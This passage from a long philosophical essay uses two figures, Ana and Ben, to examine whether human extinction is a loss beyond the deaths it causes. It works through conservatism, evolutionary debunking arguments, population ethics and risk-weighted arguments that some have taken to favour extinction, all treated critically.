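These preferences don't contradict each other, because she holds each from a different starting point. If she would replace the other species with humans, conserving what exists isn't her main concern.

The double reversal test suggests another check. Suppose natural infertility is spreading, so that humanity will end peacefully unless someone develops a cure. Humanity still exists, but continuing it now requires action. If Ana still gives it four units, she isn't merely favouring whatever happens when nobody intervenes. If she gives it two, half of her extra weight depended on survival being the default, and that half is hard to defend as a concern for humanity.

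The principle also requires something valuable to conserve. The childless ending cuts no life short, so the thing lost must be humanity itself. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think humanity is an appropriate thing to conserve, and Samuel Scheffler has argued more generally that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Mogensen adds that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by mental and physical similarity to people alive now, and exclude descendants who become radically alien. So if Ana's reason is conservation, she should also mind humanity changing slowly and voluntarily into something unrecognisable. If she wouldn't mind that, conservation explains little of the extra weight she gives to extinction.

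Even if Ana passes all these checks, two units may be too many. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, includes a passage from a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. Nebel warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalise their habits, especially where the status quo involves injustice or harm. Ana can reduce the danger by deciding how much she would give up to preserve other valuable things, such as a language or a great building, before she applies the principle to humanity.

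Ben might appeal to an ideal adviser who doesn't know whether humanity exists. This adviser would give the same weight to keeping humanity as to starting it, but only because Ben has withheld the fact whose relevance is in dispute. Nebel objects to this kind of move because it assumes that the status quo is irrelevant without giving a reason. An adviser who knows all the facts, including that humanity exists, might still endorse Ana's three units. A realist who called them mistaken would need an argument against Cohen's principle.

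### Replacing Ben's machines

If the deaths are set aside, Ben would give nothing to keep humanity going and presumably nothing to start it. The two amounts match, so he passes the button test. His hopes for the singularity are a better test of his attachment to what exists. Suppose the singularity happened long ago, and a civilisation of happy, curious machines now fills the Earth. Engineers could replace it with a new one that is 5% better by whatever measure Ben prefers. The old machines would live out their lives contentedly but make no successors. Should the engineers replace them?

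Suppose Ben says no, and would agree only if the new civilisation were at least 50% better. He is then protecting an existing civilisation in the way Cohen recommends. If he gave humanity the same protection, he would have to count its replacement by a superintelligent civilisation that was only 20% better as a loss, even if nobody died early. He can avoid this conclusion only by explaining why existing machines deserve this protection and existing humans don't.

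If Ben agrees to the 5% improvement, he is consistent, but he should also agree to the next one and the one after that, so he can't be loyal to any particular successor, including the one he is now working to bring about. He should also let humans replace the machines if the humans' lives would be slightly better. If he objects, he wants machines in particular and not just a better civilisation.

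Bostrom and Ord note that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. We can test Ben for this bias by supposing that the two civilisations are equally good. If he would replace humans with machines in a human world, and machines with humans in a machine world, he is attracted to change itself. That would be as hard to defend as Ana's attachment to the present if she had no further reason for it.

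## Testing by where the preference comes from

Ben can also ask how Ana came to mind extinction. Suppose he tells her that she dreads an empty world only because evolution made her ancestors want descendants. This is a debunking argument, one that concludes a belief is unjustified because its cause does not track the truth. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same structure in disputes about colour, mathematics, religion and time. Yudkowsky used such an argument in 1998, when he was a singularity advocate.

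### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out two premises and a conclusion. Applied to Ana, they are:

- **Causal premise:** Ana believes that an empty world would be a great loss because evolution disposed her to feel that way.
- **Epistemic premise:** Evolution does not track the truth about what is valuable.
- **Conclusion:** Ana's belief is unjustified.

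Every belief has a cause, so Ben needs both premises. Kahane's clearest example of a bad cause is deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. The result has no connection with the truth, and someone who realises this can't reasonably keep the belief.

His other example is Karl Marx, whose views on alienation supposedly came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, we would still have to look at Marx's reasons. The disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had good grounds to believe, or he might have found good grounds later. The causal premise therefore has to be that the bad cause explains the belief so fully that nothing connected with the truth contributed.

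This answers some simple accusations of bias. The essay *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* blames disaster films for making people too ready to believe that extinction is worth worrying about. But if a film got Ana thinking and she then considered the arguments, the film's influence doesn't count against her preference. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and that this is no objection to relativity.

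Debunking is most powerful when someone has no further reasons to give. Ana can say that extinction would end friendship and science, but if Ben keeps asking why those are worth having, she will eventually answer that they just seem worth having. If something unrelated to the truth produced that intuition, she has no other support for her view. Ben's principle that nothing is lost unless someone is there to lose it may also rest on an intuition.

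### Whether evolution would favour it

Street thinks natural selection shaped our values indirectly. It acted on basic tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and those tendencies then influenced the judgements people reach by reflection. Some of these tendencies spread through kin selection. Relatives tend to share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives also helps copies of itself. A tendency to return favours could spread because it brought favours back. Street lists six widespread judgements that selection would explain, including that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, but none of them is about the species.

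We might still expect natural selection to have made people dread extinction. Growiec and Prettner find, from a "selfish gene" perspective, that having children can offset at least part of the risk of individual death, but not the risk of extinction. A gene can survive its carrier's death in the carrier's children, but extinction leaves no copies.

A gene for preventing extinction would spread only if it left its carriers with more descendants than other people, and preventing extinction helps everybody equally. Suppose carriers protect the whole species and have 1% fewer children as a result, while everyone else gets the same protection. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then falls by 1% each generation and halves about every 69 generations, or roughly every 1,700 years. Over the history of *Homo sapiens*, the gene would almost disappear.

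Natural selection could more easily favor loyalty to one's own band, if bands without loyal members died out more often. But that loyalty differs from concern for humanity's survival, and people have often acted on it by attacking neighboring bands. Street imagines that we had evolved like social insects, with an overwhelming inclination to serve the entire community, but even an ant normally serves only its own colony.

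### A recent idea and some old attachments

The idea of human extinction is also too new for selection to have acted on it. Thomas Moynihan, who studies the history of the idea, says in Futures Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan* that, with a few earlier exceptions, people began to worry about causing their own extinction around 1900, about five generations ago. He says the worry grew after the First World War.

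Ben can reply that an animal can have a tendency without a concept of what it achieves. A bird feeds its chicks without any concept of reproduction. So the history rules out an inherited preference about extinction as such, but older tendencies may still produce one now that people have the idea of extinction.

Someone arguing that the preference is a bias might point to ugly parts of the history of ideas about extinction. The London Review of Books' *Vanished* discusses Sadiah Qureshi's account of how past scientific views on extinction were entangled in British and North American imperial ventures. Her cases include the Beothuk people of Canada, whom others declared extinct. But if this history has left us with a bias, it could just as well be a readiness to accept extinction as a horror of it.

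A more plausible origin is love of particular people and things. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* argues that people care about their children's future, and about institutions such as countries that they hope will secure it. Extinction would end both, but on this account nobody cares about the species itself.

Ana has already placed both disasters after the end of her family line. She can now move them to the year 5000, when eight billion people are alive and everyone has forgotten her country, her language and everything she worked on. Suppose that for this later date she treats a 1% chance of extinction as equal to a 4% chance of the 99% disaster, instead of 5%. She is then giving extinction the weight of 31.7 billion deaths, 23.7 billion more than it would cause. Her original extra weight was 31.6 billion, so about a quarter of it was for things that belong to her own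 time. Love of family and country doesn't explain the remaining three-quarters.

It may still explain how she came to have the preference. A boy who takes up the piano to please his teacher can come to love music for its own sake.

This helps Ana less than she might hope, because Kahane says it makes no difference whether evolution favoured a disposition or produced it as a by-product or by chance. If anything, a disposition that arose by chance is closer to a coin flip. If parental love is unconnected with the truth about value, whatever grew out of it may be too. But a good deal of culture and reflection lies between love of one's children and concern for strangers in the year 5000, and Ben would have to show that none of it was a response to good reasons. Coleman and colleagues also found in their surveys that people reach different conclusions, so people can resist any innate push towards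 Ana's view.

### What else the argument would discredit

Street thinks evolution favored certain evaluative tendencies because they linked situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Parents who felt they had to protect their children left more descendants, whether or not there are independent truths about what parents ought to do. A realist might say instead that our ancestors did better because they could tell what they really had reason to do, but Street thinks her explanation is simpler. If she is right and there are independent truths about value, evolution would have led us to them only by chance.

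Ben can use this argument against Ana, but it also applies to him. He objects to the deaths and suffering in a catastrophe, and natural selection explains fear of death and dislike of pain far more easily than concern for a species. Ana rates extinction as being as bad as 39.6 billion deaths. Eight billion of those are real deaths, which Ben counts too, and evolution explains concern about them more readily than it explains the rest of her figure. An argument that discredits every value with an evolved origin would also discredit his reason for objecting to mass murder.

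Ben may answer that anyone who has been in pain knows it is bad. Street responds that after certain drugs or operations, some patients report feeling the same sensation but no longer being bothered by it. If "pain" means only the sensation, it is hard to see why it is bad for a patient who doesn't mind it. If it includes minding, its badness seems to depend on an attitude. Some realists reply that they never denied this, and claim only that pain is bad whatever people *believe* about it. That seems reasonable, and Ben could give the same reply and keep his objection to suffering. But to answer Ana, he also needs to show that only suffering and death matter, and this reply doesn't establish that.

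Kahane also points out that the argument works only if there are independent moral facts for a belief to track. An antirealist has no basis for calling Ana's values "off track", because he denies that such facts exist, but he can still ask whether she would reject those values if she knew their history.

Kahane concludes that debunking arguments undermine all, none, or some of our values, and that if they undermine only some, they probably still undermine very many, including the most basic. Ben needs a much more selective result that removes Ana's extra weight without undermining anything he cares about.

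### Whether impartial principles escape

According to Kahane, the utilitarian Peter Singer accepts that evolution explains why we favour relatives and people who return favours. But impartial concern for everyone is not adaptive, so Singer thinks it rests on a "rational intuition" that the evolutionary argument doesn't undermine. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later gave a similar defence of the principle of universal benevolence, which they took from Sidgwick. If they are right, Ben can object to eight billion deaths because everyone's good counts equally.

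Ana can use the same defence, because the calculation above shows that protecting the whole species isn't adaptive either. If not being adaptive counts in favour of universal benevolence, it should also count in favour of her preference. The principle of universal benevolence also isn't obviously limited to people already alive. Sidgwick, who held it, called universal childlessness the greatest of conceivable crimes. But like Parfit's argument, the principle gives Ana no reason to want humans in particular.

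Kahane doubts that anything escapes debunking so easily. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone objects that his backyard is nothing special, so if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Likewise, if concern for our relatives is an evolutionary accident, extending it to everyone doesn't make it more justified. Universal benevolence also needs an account of what is good for people, and beliefs about pleasure and pain are among the easiest to debunk.

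The grass example assumes that the wider concern has no support except the narrower one. But someone might think about agony and realise that a stranger's agony is bad, without starting from her love for a cousin. Singer's defenders could add that reason evolved for other purposes but now lets us do astrophysics, so perhaps it lets us grasp moral truths too.

Street replies to this comparison that grasping independent moral truths would take a complex, specialised ability, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if that ability arose by accident from something unrelated. If it didn't arise by accident, the realist is back to claiming that selection tracked moral truth. She also argues that we can't correct our values by reflection alone, because we always judge some values by others that evolution influenced too. The comparison with astrophysics seems weak to me anyway, because we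 can't check universal benevolence against anything like the observations astronomers use to test their predictions.

### Arrogance or sentiment

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar gives a more personal explanation of preferences like Ana's, charging that concern about a future without humans is either arrogance about what our presence adds to the world or misplaced sentiment. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* quotes a question from the book: "What is so special about a world that contains moral agents and rational deliberators?"

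Ana might answer that only moral agents can notice how much suffering a world contains and set out to reduce it. This would not persuade Benatar, whom Mogensen quotes as thinking it would be better if there were "no more conscious life", since there would then be no suffering to reduce.

The charge of arrogance adds little to Benatar's case. Arrogance means overrating oneself, so Ana is arrogant only if humans add less to the world than she thinks. Benatar believes his asymmetry between pleasure and pain shows that they do. Ana is mistaken if the asymmetry holds, whatever her character, but she may be rating humanity correctly if it fails. Arrogance also poorly explains why so many of Schubert's participants gave extra weight to the extinction of zebras.

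Grief for a friend is also a sentiment, and people don't think that discredits it. Sentiment is misplaced when its object lacks the qualities that inspired it, like affection for a pen pal who turns out to be a fraud. Ana's sentiment would be misplaced if future people were going to be cruel and wretched, and Benatar would have to show that from evidence about their lives.

He has also said in The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism* that some people find his view unthinkable partly because they can't correctly imagine a world without sentient life. He may be right about some of them. It is easy to picture an empty street and find it lonely, although nobody is there to feel lonely. But people who can't imagine such a world may also fail to feel what it lacks, so this explanation could count against Ben's view as much as Ana's.

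### Whether the date matters

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) allows people like Ana to care about extinction, but argues that it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view when humanity disappears. It matters to us personally because we want successors who will think about us and our work after we die. He thinks this wish can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life, much like the ordinary wish for children. But it can also become pathological, as when people have children regardless of the misery those children will face, and the prospect of serious harm to later generations can override it.

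If Lenman is right, Ana's concern has a respectable origin, but she can't expect a visitor from another planet to share it. Trisel (2004) argues in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts* that the significance of what we do doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. That would weaken even Ana's personal reason, since her work could be worth doing without successors to remember it.

People sometimes put the impersonal point more crudely, saying that we needn't worry about extinction because we will die out eventually. *Don't Cancel Humanity* answers that a young person's mortality is no reason for her to embrace an early death. This is a good answer to the crude version, but Lenman can still say that an early death is bad *for* the young person, and that humanity isn't a person for whom an early end could be bad.

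*Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction soon would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. This explains why the date of extinction could matter without appealing to how much welfare people would miss. But the explanation applies only until the business is done, and Lenman could ask whether the business matters to anyone except us.

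The date of extinction might also matter because of what would happen in the additional time. In an abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton reports the objection that failing to postpone extinction matters terribly if the lost future is utopian, but not if it is dystopian. Ana can say that good lives and discoveries between 2100 and 3000 would matter from any point of view, without claiming that 3000 is a better date in itself. Lenman's conclusion then depends on whether she is right.

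Lenman makes a related claim, that we can think extinction is bad only from a "generation-centered perspective". Cholbi disputes this in a critique of Scheffler that he also applies to Lenman. He argues that people with a wide range of outlooks can reasonably hope that others will live on after them. If he is right, Ana's preference needn't come from one generation's concerns about its own legacy.

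### Where Ben's indifference comes from

Evolution may explain Ben's calm at least as well as it explains Ana's horror. Kahane quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who asks us to suppose that faraway children fail to move us only because our ancestors could never interact with anyone far away, and asks whether we could then, in good conscience, go on ignoring them. Our ancestors had even less chance to help people a million years ahead, so selection gave us no particular feeling for them. Ben may be mistaking this lack of feeling for an insight. Kahane warns against concluding that we must therefore care about everyone, because caring about nobody would also remove the inconsistency between how we treat near and distant people.

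Ben may also have motives of his own. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which more and more people want to destroy humanity. Some want justice for past genocides or environmental harm, a fresh start with AI, or an end to human unhappiness, and others enjoy the power. Ben doesn't want anyone killed, but a mild form of the same resentment or hope could leave him calm about humanity's end.

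A low opinion of humanity can rest on reasons rather than prejudice. Mogensen cites Taylor, who thought that other living things would most likely greet our extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'", and May, who takes seriously the idea that it would be desirable because people inflict so much torment on animals. Ana can dispute these reasons. Ben can test whether his opinion comes from a grudge instead by imagining a distant species that has exactly our record of kindness and cruelty but has never harmed him. If he would regret its peaceful end but not ours, humanity's record doesn't explain the difference.

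He may hope that the singularity will let him live for ever. To find out whether this affects his judgement, he can imagine that it will begin a century after his death. Suppose he now treats a 1% chance of the childless ending as equal to a 0.5% chance of the 99% disaster. If W is the weight he gives to that ending,

1% × W = 0.5% × 7.92 billion, so W = 3.96 billion deaths.

Nobody dies early if humanity ends because people stop having children, so all the weight Ben gives to avoiding that ending is in addition to the weight he gives to early deaths. He believed all along that extinction involves a further loss, but his hopes for himself had hidden this belief.

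He may also have a professional stake. If he owns shares in an AI company, it is convenient for him to believe that nothing would be lost if machines replaced us. Ana could have a stake too, if she works for a charity that raises money to prevent extinction. Their colleagues' agreement should reassure neither of them, because people who dread machine successors probably seldom choose to build them, and people who don't mind extinction probably seldom look for work preventing it. Kahane reports a similar point by Tim Mulgan about the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people pleasant illusions. Philosophers agree that it refutes the view that only pleasure is good, but many undergraduates don't, and few of those go on to become philosophers.

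If Ben gives up his indifference when he sees that it came from a hope of living forever, it was a bias by the standard of informed reflection. But if he accepted his principle for good reasons before he had any stake in the singularity, his shares are irrelevant. If he accepted it afterwards, he should ask whether he would find the arguments convincing without the shares, and he may not be able to tell. Showing that Ben is indifferent to extinction for a bad reason would at most improve Ana's position relative to his, because he could still be right that an empty world is no loss.

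## Whether concern for future welfare supports it

Ana still needs a positive reason to mind the empty world. The reason philosophers have developed most fully is the welfare of the people who would have lived in it. Ben already accepts part of this reason, since he wants people's lives to go well and objects to a catastrophe on that ground. Whether that concern should extend to people who may never exist is a question for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

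### Ana's factor of five on the total view

On the total view, concern for future welfare should support a strong preference against human extinction. One outcome is better than another if it has a larger sum of lifetime welfare across everyone who ever lives, with lives worth living counted as positive and lives not worth living as negative. As Mogensen explains, another good life adds the same amount however many people there already are, so the lives that extinction prevents can easily outweigh the lives it ends.

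Suppose that 80 billion more people will live if humanity survives. At ten billion lives per century, that takes about 800 years. Suppose too that their lives will be as good as ours, and that losing one of them is as bad as one death. Extinction then costs eight billion deaths and 80 billion later lives, which makes it 11 times as bad as its deaths alone. Ana treats it as about five times as bad (39.6 billion deaths instead of eight billion). If w is the weight she gives each later life,

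8 billion + w × 80 billion = 39.6 billion, so w ≈ 0.4.

The total view therefore supports Ana's preference, but it implies she should give extinction more than twice the weight she does. The gap widens if we count each death as the loss of only the rest of a person's life. If the average victim loses half a life, preventing a whole later life is as bad as two deaths, and extinction is 21 times as bad as the deaths it causes.

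Ana's figure looks tiny if we assume a longer future. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) assumes ten billion people at a time for the billion years that Earth may stay habitable, or ten billion billion years of human life. If a war killed 99% of people and the population recovered within a thousand years, it would eliminate a little under 8,000 billion of those years. Extinction would eliminate more than a million times as many. On the total view, Ana should therefore choose the certainty of such a war over a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

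The same arithmetic would redirect charity toward preventing extinction. In Pettigrew's example, a donation for malaria nets has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so it adds 630 expected years of life. The same sum could instead lower the chance of extinction by only one in a million billion, which would add about 9,000 expected years.

Ana's figure is easier to defend if humanity is unlikely to last. Suppose that in each century after this one, humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out before the century ends. The expected number of further completed centuries is (1 − r)/r. If r is one in nine, that is eight centuries, or 80 billion lives. But she would have to be confident that the danger never passes. If there is even a 1% chance that humanity becomes safe and lasts a million years, that chance adds a trillion expected lives, and on the total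 view her factor of five is again far too low.

Ben may reply that a view with such demanding implications is probably false. The total view's best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any large, happy population, the view ranks some much bigger population higher, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Critical-level views avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. A new life then improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds that level, so being worth living is not enough.

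Such a view could explain Ana's 0.4. If later lives have an average welfare of 50 and the critical level is 30, each adds 20 on average, or 0.4 of its welfare. The deaths still count in full, because the people who die exist either way. But the view also implies that the birth of someone with a welfare of 20 makes the world worse, even though that person's life is worth living. If later lives were generally like that, Ana would have to welcome extinction, apart from the deaths it would cause.

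### Whether anyone loses by not being born

Ben's principle is a form of the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Narveson's version is that we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people. Both imply that Ana should count only the eight billion deaths. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, suggests that the common aversion to extinction comes from imagining that it involves painful deaths, which are already bad on a person-affecting view.

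One reply is that extinction harms the people who would otherwise have been born. Da Silva rejects this because people who never exist can't be harmed. He finds more promise in the philosopher Jeff McMahan's proposal that being born can be good for someone without being *better* for her than never existing. McMahan calls this a non-comparative benefit. On this view, the history of the world is worse if billions of people who could have had such benefits never exist, even though this makes none of them worse off.

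The person-affecting view also has trouble with the people who *will* exist. Policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, different people will exist under a different policy. Suppose we use up the world's resources and leave our descendants poor but with lives worth living. We haven't made them worse off, because they wouldn't have existed if we had saved more. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Ben presumably thinks it would be bad to leave people poor, but his principle doesn't explain why.

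Finneron-Burns defends a view similar to Ben's on different grounds. As a contractualist, she thinks an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People who never exist can't reject anything, so extinction doesn't give anyone a complaint merely by preventing future lives. Living people can still object to early death, pain, and the distress of knowing that nothing will come after them.

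Her argument conflicts with Ana's preference less directly than it seems to, because contractualism is a theory of what people owe each other, while Ana is ranking outcomes. Ana can accept that nobody wrongs anybody when everyone chooses not to have children, and still think the result is a great loss. Contractualism would mainly limit what she can demand of others. For example, she couldn't demand that couples have children they don't want.

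### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

Many people think there is a strong reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones, a view philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. If a couple know that their child would live in constant agony, that seems a decisive reason not to have it, even though the child wouldn't otherwise have existed. But if the child would be happy, that doesn't seem to oblige them to have it.

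Concern for future welfare appears to favour extinction if it counts future people's misery against creating them but gives their happiness no weight. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines a generation deciding whether to continue the human race. Among the billions of people who would follow, a few would surely be miserable, so on this view it would be better to stop.

Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow. The numbers below are each person's lifetime welfare.

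| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One miserable life, one happy life | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The third outcome seems better than the second, because the same people exist and one of them gains four units while another loses two. By the asymmetry, the first outcome isn't better than the second, since the second only adds lives worth living. If the first outcome were better than the third, it would also be better than the second, and it isn't. So the first outcome isn't better than the third, even though the third contains a miserable life that the first lacks.

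Holtug's argument assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, and anyone who accepts the asymmetry has good reason to reject that assumption. The philosopher John Broome calls the neutral value of happy lives "greedy", because adding a happy life can cancel out something bad and leave the combination neutral. We can't avoid this by saying that adding a happy life leaves the world exactly as good as before. If that were true, a world with one person would be exactly as good as a world with a second person whose welfare is five, and exactly as good as a world where her welfare is six. Her having five would then be as good as her having six. So the world with the added life has to be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without it.

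This rescues Ana from the conclusion that extinction is preferable, but it doesn't give her much else, because the neutral value can cancel good things too. Suppose one person has a welfare of five in the first world. In the second, that person has six and an added person has one. In the third, both have five. The third world isn't better than the first, because it only adds a good life, but it is better than the second. So the second can't be better than the first either, although the original person gains from it. Even if continuing humanity brought other benefits, the happy lives that came with it could cancel them.

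Mogensen uses similar reasoning against Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence always harms people. Benatar accepts that a life with mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has one unit of pleasure in each of two periods. A life with five units of pleasure in the first period and one unit of pain in the second seems better, so it can't be worse than never existing. To block this, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth going through some pain for greater happiness later, even though people do so whenever they train for a race they enjoy.

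### Whether the later lives would be good

So far we have assumed that later people will live as well as we do. Ana's 0.4 might reflect doubt about this. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that later lives will be as good as ours and a 30% chance that they will be as bad as ours are good, a later life is worth on average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times one of ours. Her factor of five is then what the total view requires for a future of 80 billion lives. If she thought the two chances were equal, concern for future welfare would give her no reason to consider extinction worse than the deaths alone.

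Surveys give grounds for optimism about human lives. Mogensen cites one in which about 84% of people worldwide said they were very happy or quite happy, though some philosophers think people exaggerate. But the total view also counts the welfare of animals, and a surviving humanity will probably go on farming some of them and displacing others. Displacing wild animals counts against human survival if their lives are worth living, and in favour of it if their lives are mostly misery.

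*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, makes the best-developed case for optimism. They assume that our descendants will settle other planets, because nearly all the people who might ever live would live in such futures. They first projected present conditions onto that future and found that the result depends on how much weight animals receive. It is positive if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more influence.

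Brauner and Grosse-Holz then argue more generally from what powerful future people will want. Those people's concerns for others could match the ones we would have after careful reflection. They could also be unrelated to ours, so that future people care about things we find neutral, or opposed to ours, so that future people try to produce exactly what we think bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think opposition is much less likely than agreement, because far more people are kind than cruel, and very few of the things someone might want are the exact reverse of what we want. Future people who want others to be happy would have the technology to create a great deal of happiness.

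This is a good reason to expect deliberate good to exceed deliberate evil, but most harm need not be deliberate. People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Suppose that 10% of futures aim at happiness and score +10, 1% aim at misery and score −10, and the other 89% are indifferent and score −1 through side effects. The average is

0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 − 0.89 × 1 = 0.01.

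If the side effects are slightly worse, the average becomes negative even though people who want happiness still outnumber those who want misery by ten to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this danger, especially for conscious machines that people might create as tools and then ignore. They think a little concern for such beings would help a lot. That may be true, but hardly anyone two centuries ago foresaw factory farming, and there may be other forms of cruelty that we can't foresee.

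A deeper objection is that we may not be able to add happiness and suffering together. Many people would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness followed. If they are right to refuse, some agony outweighs any amount of happiness, and a future that contains such agony may be worse than none. The philosopher Roger Crisp has raised this possibility as a reason to doubt that extinction would be bad, though he doesn't claim it would be good. People may refuse only because they can't imagine a vast amount of happiness, but they can't fully imagine the torture either.

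Mogensen describes, but doesn't endorse, a view that rejects simply adding up welfare and reaches the opposite result. If we rank lives first by higher goods, such as creativity and understanding, and use lower pleasures only to break ties, no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh one life rich in the higher goods. The best human lives might then justify any number of farmed chickens whose lives are slightly bad.

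Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that if humans went extinct, another species might evolve a civilisation on Earth, or aliens might settle the planets that humans would have settled. If our reflective values come partly from human culture and human brains, a human civilisation will probably satisfy them better than an alien one. A pessimist who expects human space settlement to go badly should therefore expect alien settlement to go worse, which weakens the case for preferring extinction. But an optimist should regret extinction a little less, because another civilisation might do some good in our place.

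### How opinion divided in 2025

People who agree that welfare matters impartially still disagree about how much priority to give preventing extinction. In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether the next talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. The forum's *Discussion Thread* includes some of the reasons voters gave.

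Several voters who favoured preventing extinction thought extinction was easier to influence, since few of our actions have predictable effects on the distant future. One added that most moral frameworks recommend preventing it, whereas any vision we tried to impose on the future might look bad to people a century from now. A voter on the other side expected the far future to be bad on average, and so thought that reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Another, who held a person-affecting view much like Ben's, didn't want humanity to die out soon, but from an impartial standpoint hardly cared whether it happened in 500 years or 600. One voter had "genuinely no idea", and another called this the most honest answer.

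The thread shows that Ana can't reach her conclusion from impartial concern alone, because she also needs a view about what the future will be like. The comments don't measure support for her preference, though. Someone could think extinction an enormous loss and still vote to improve the future because other people are already working to prevent extinction. The organisers also defined "our" as broadly as Bostrom defines humanity, so a takeover by machines needn't count as extinction. At least one voter ignored this definition because it was so far from the usual meaning.

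### A pill that ends humanity

Even if future lives would be good, people alive now might gain enough to make up for the loss of those lives. Da Silva imagines a pill that raises each person to the highest possible level of flourishing but makes them infertile. Everyone agrees to take it, and humanity ends without pain or grief when the last person dies.

If the pill prevents 80 billion later lives as good as ours, each of the eight billion people taking it has to gain the equivalent of ten ordinary lives to make up for the loss. If it prevents a million-year future of 100 trillion lives, each has to gain the equivalent of 12,500. Ana's extra weight is only 31.6 billion deaths, so she should accept the pill if it gave each person a little under four additional lives' worth of welfare, while any gain is enough on Ben's principle.

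Da Silva concludes that extinction is not necessarily bad, whether we judge outcomes by total welfare, average welfare or the highest quality of life that people reach. He concedes that people with human bodies and minds probably couldn't feel enough happiness to make up for the loss of millions of years, so the pill would have to take them well beyond present human limits. He also says that if happiness has a fixed limit, refusing the pill must be better if the future is long enough.

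His argument succeeds against anyone who gives preventing extinction absolute priority. Ana gives it only a large weight, so the pill is more useful for measuring her preference than for refuting it. If she would refuse a pill worth ten or even a hundred lives to each person, either her figure of 31.6 billion deaths was too low or the welfare of later people isn't her main reason.

Da Silva is answering Larry Temkin, who imagined a less powerful pill that would give everyone alive a wonderful life of 120 years. Temkin thought it would be terrible to take the pill if doing so led to extinction. On the total view, he is right about his pill. If people now live to 80 and the pill merely adds years, 40 more years each for eight billion people is worth about four billion ordinary lives, not 80 billion. But Temkin would also refuse immortality if it meant a world without children, and his reason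 doesn't seem to be about the amount of welfare.

### Whether survival is too risky

Even if the future will probably be good, we might think it unwise to take the chance that it will be terrible. Pettigrew builds on this thought to argue that, on fairly ordinary utilitarian assumptions, someone averse to risk should prefer extinction.

Take a toy case. If humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that the future is worth +100 and a 20% chance that it is worth −200. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is

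0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = +40,

so someone who goes by expected value chooses survival.

Pettigrew thinks that rational people need not maximize expected value. His example is a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, an average of 50. Yet it seems sensible for her to choose the first, because it guarantees her a good day. She would enjoy the hundredth species as much as the first, but she gives a bad result more weight than its probability.

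Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed from earlier work in economics, allows for this. We start with the worst outcome, since we are sure to get at least that. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied not by the probability p of getting it but by r(p), where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, and the second reserve is worth only 25 birds to Sheila. In the toy case, the worst outcome is −200, and there is an 80% chance of doing 300 better, so survival is worth

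−200 + 0.8² × 300 = −200 + 192 = −8.

Extinction is still worth 0, so this person prefers it. If the bad future were only as bad as the good one is good (−100 instead of −200), survival would be worth −100 + 0.64 × 200 = +28, and the person would prefer survival. With the bad future at −200, the person prefers extinction when r(p) is p raised to a power of about 1.8 or more.

Mogensen reports a version of Pettigrew's model in which survival looks far safer. Most of the probability goes to a middling future. A long, happy future has a chance of one in 100,000 and a long, miserable one a chance of one in ten million. The two are equally extreme and the happy future is a hundred times likelier, so expected value favours survival. But squaring the happy future's probability cuts its weight to one in ten billion, while the miserable one gets a weight of about two in ten million, 2,000 times as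 much. In this model, even a power of about 1.4 instead of 2 is enough to make extinction preferable.

Ana might say that she isn't averse to risk. Pettigrew replies that when we act on behalf of others, we should combine the risk attitudes of everyone our choice affects, giving more weight to the cautious ones, rather than rely on our own. He recognises that many people will find the conclusion troubling, and he examines how they might resist it.

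### Replies to the argument from risk

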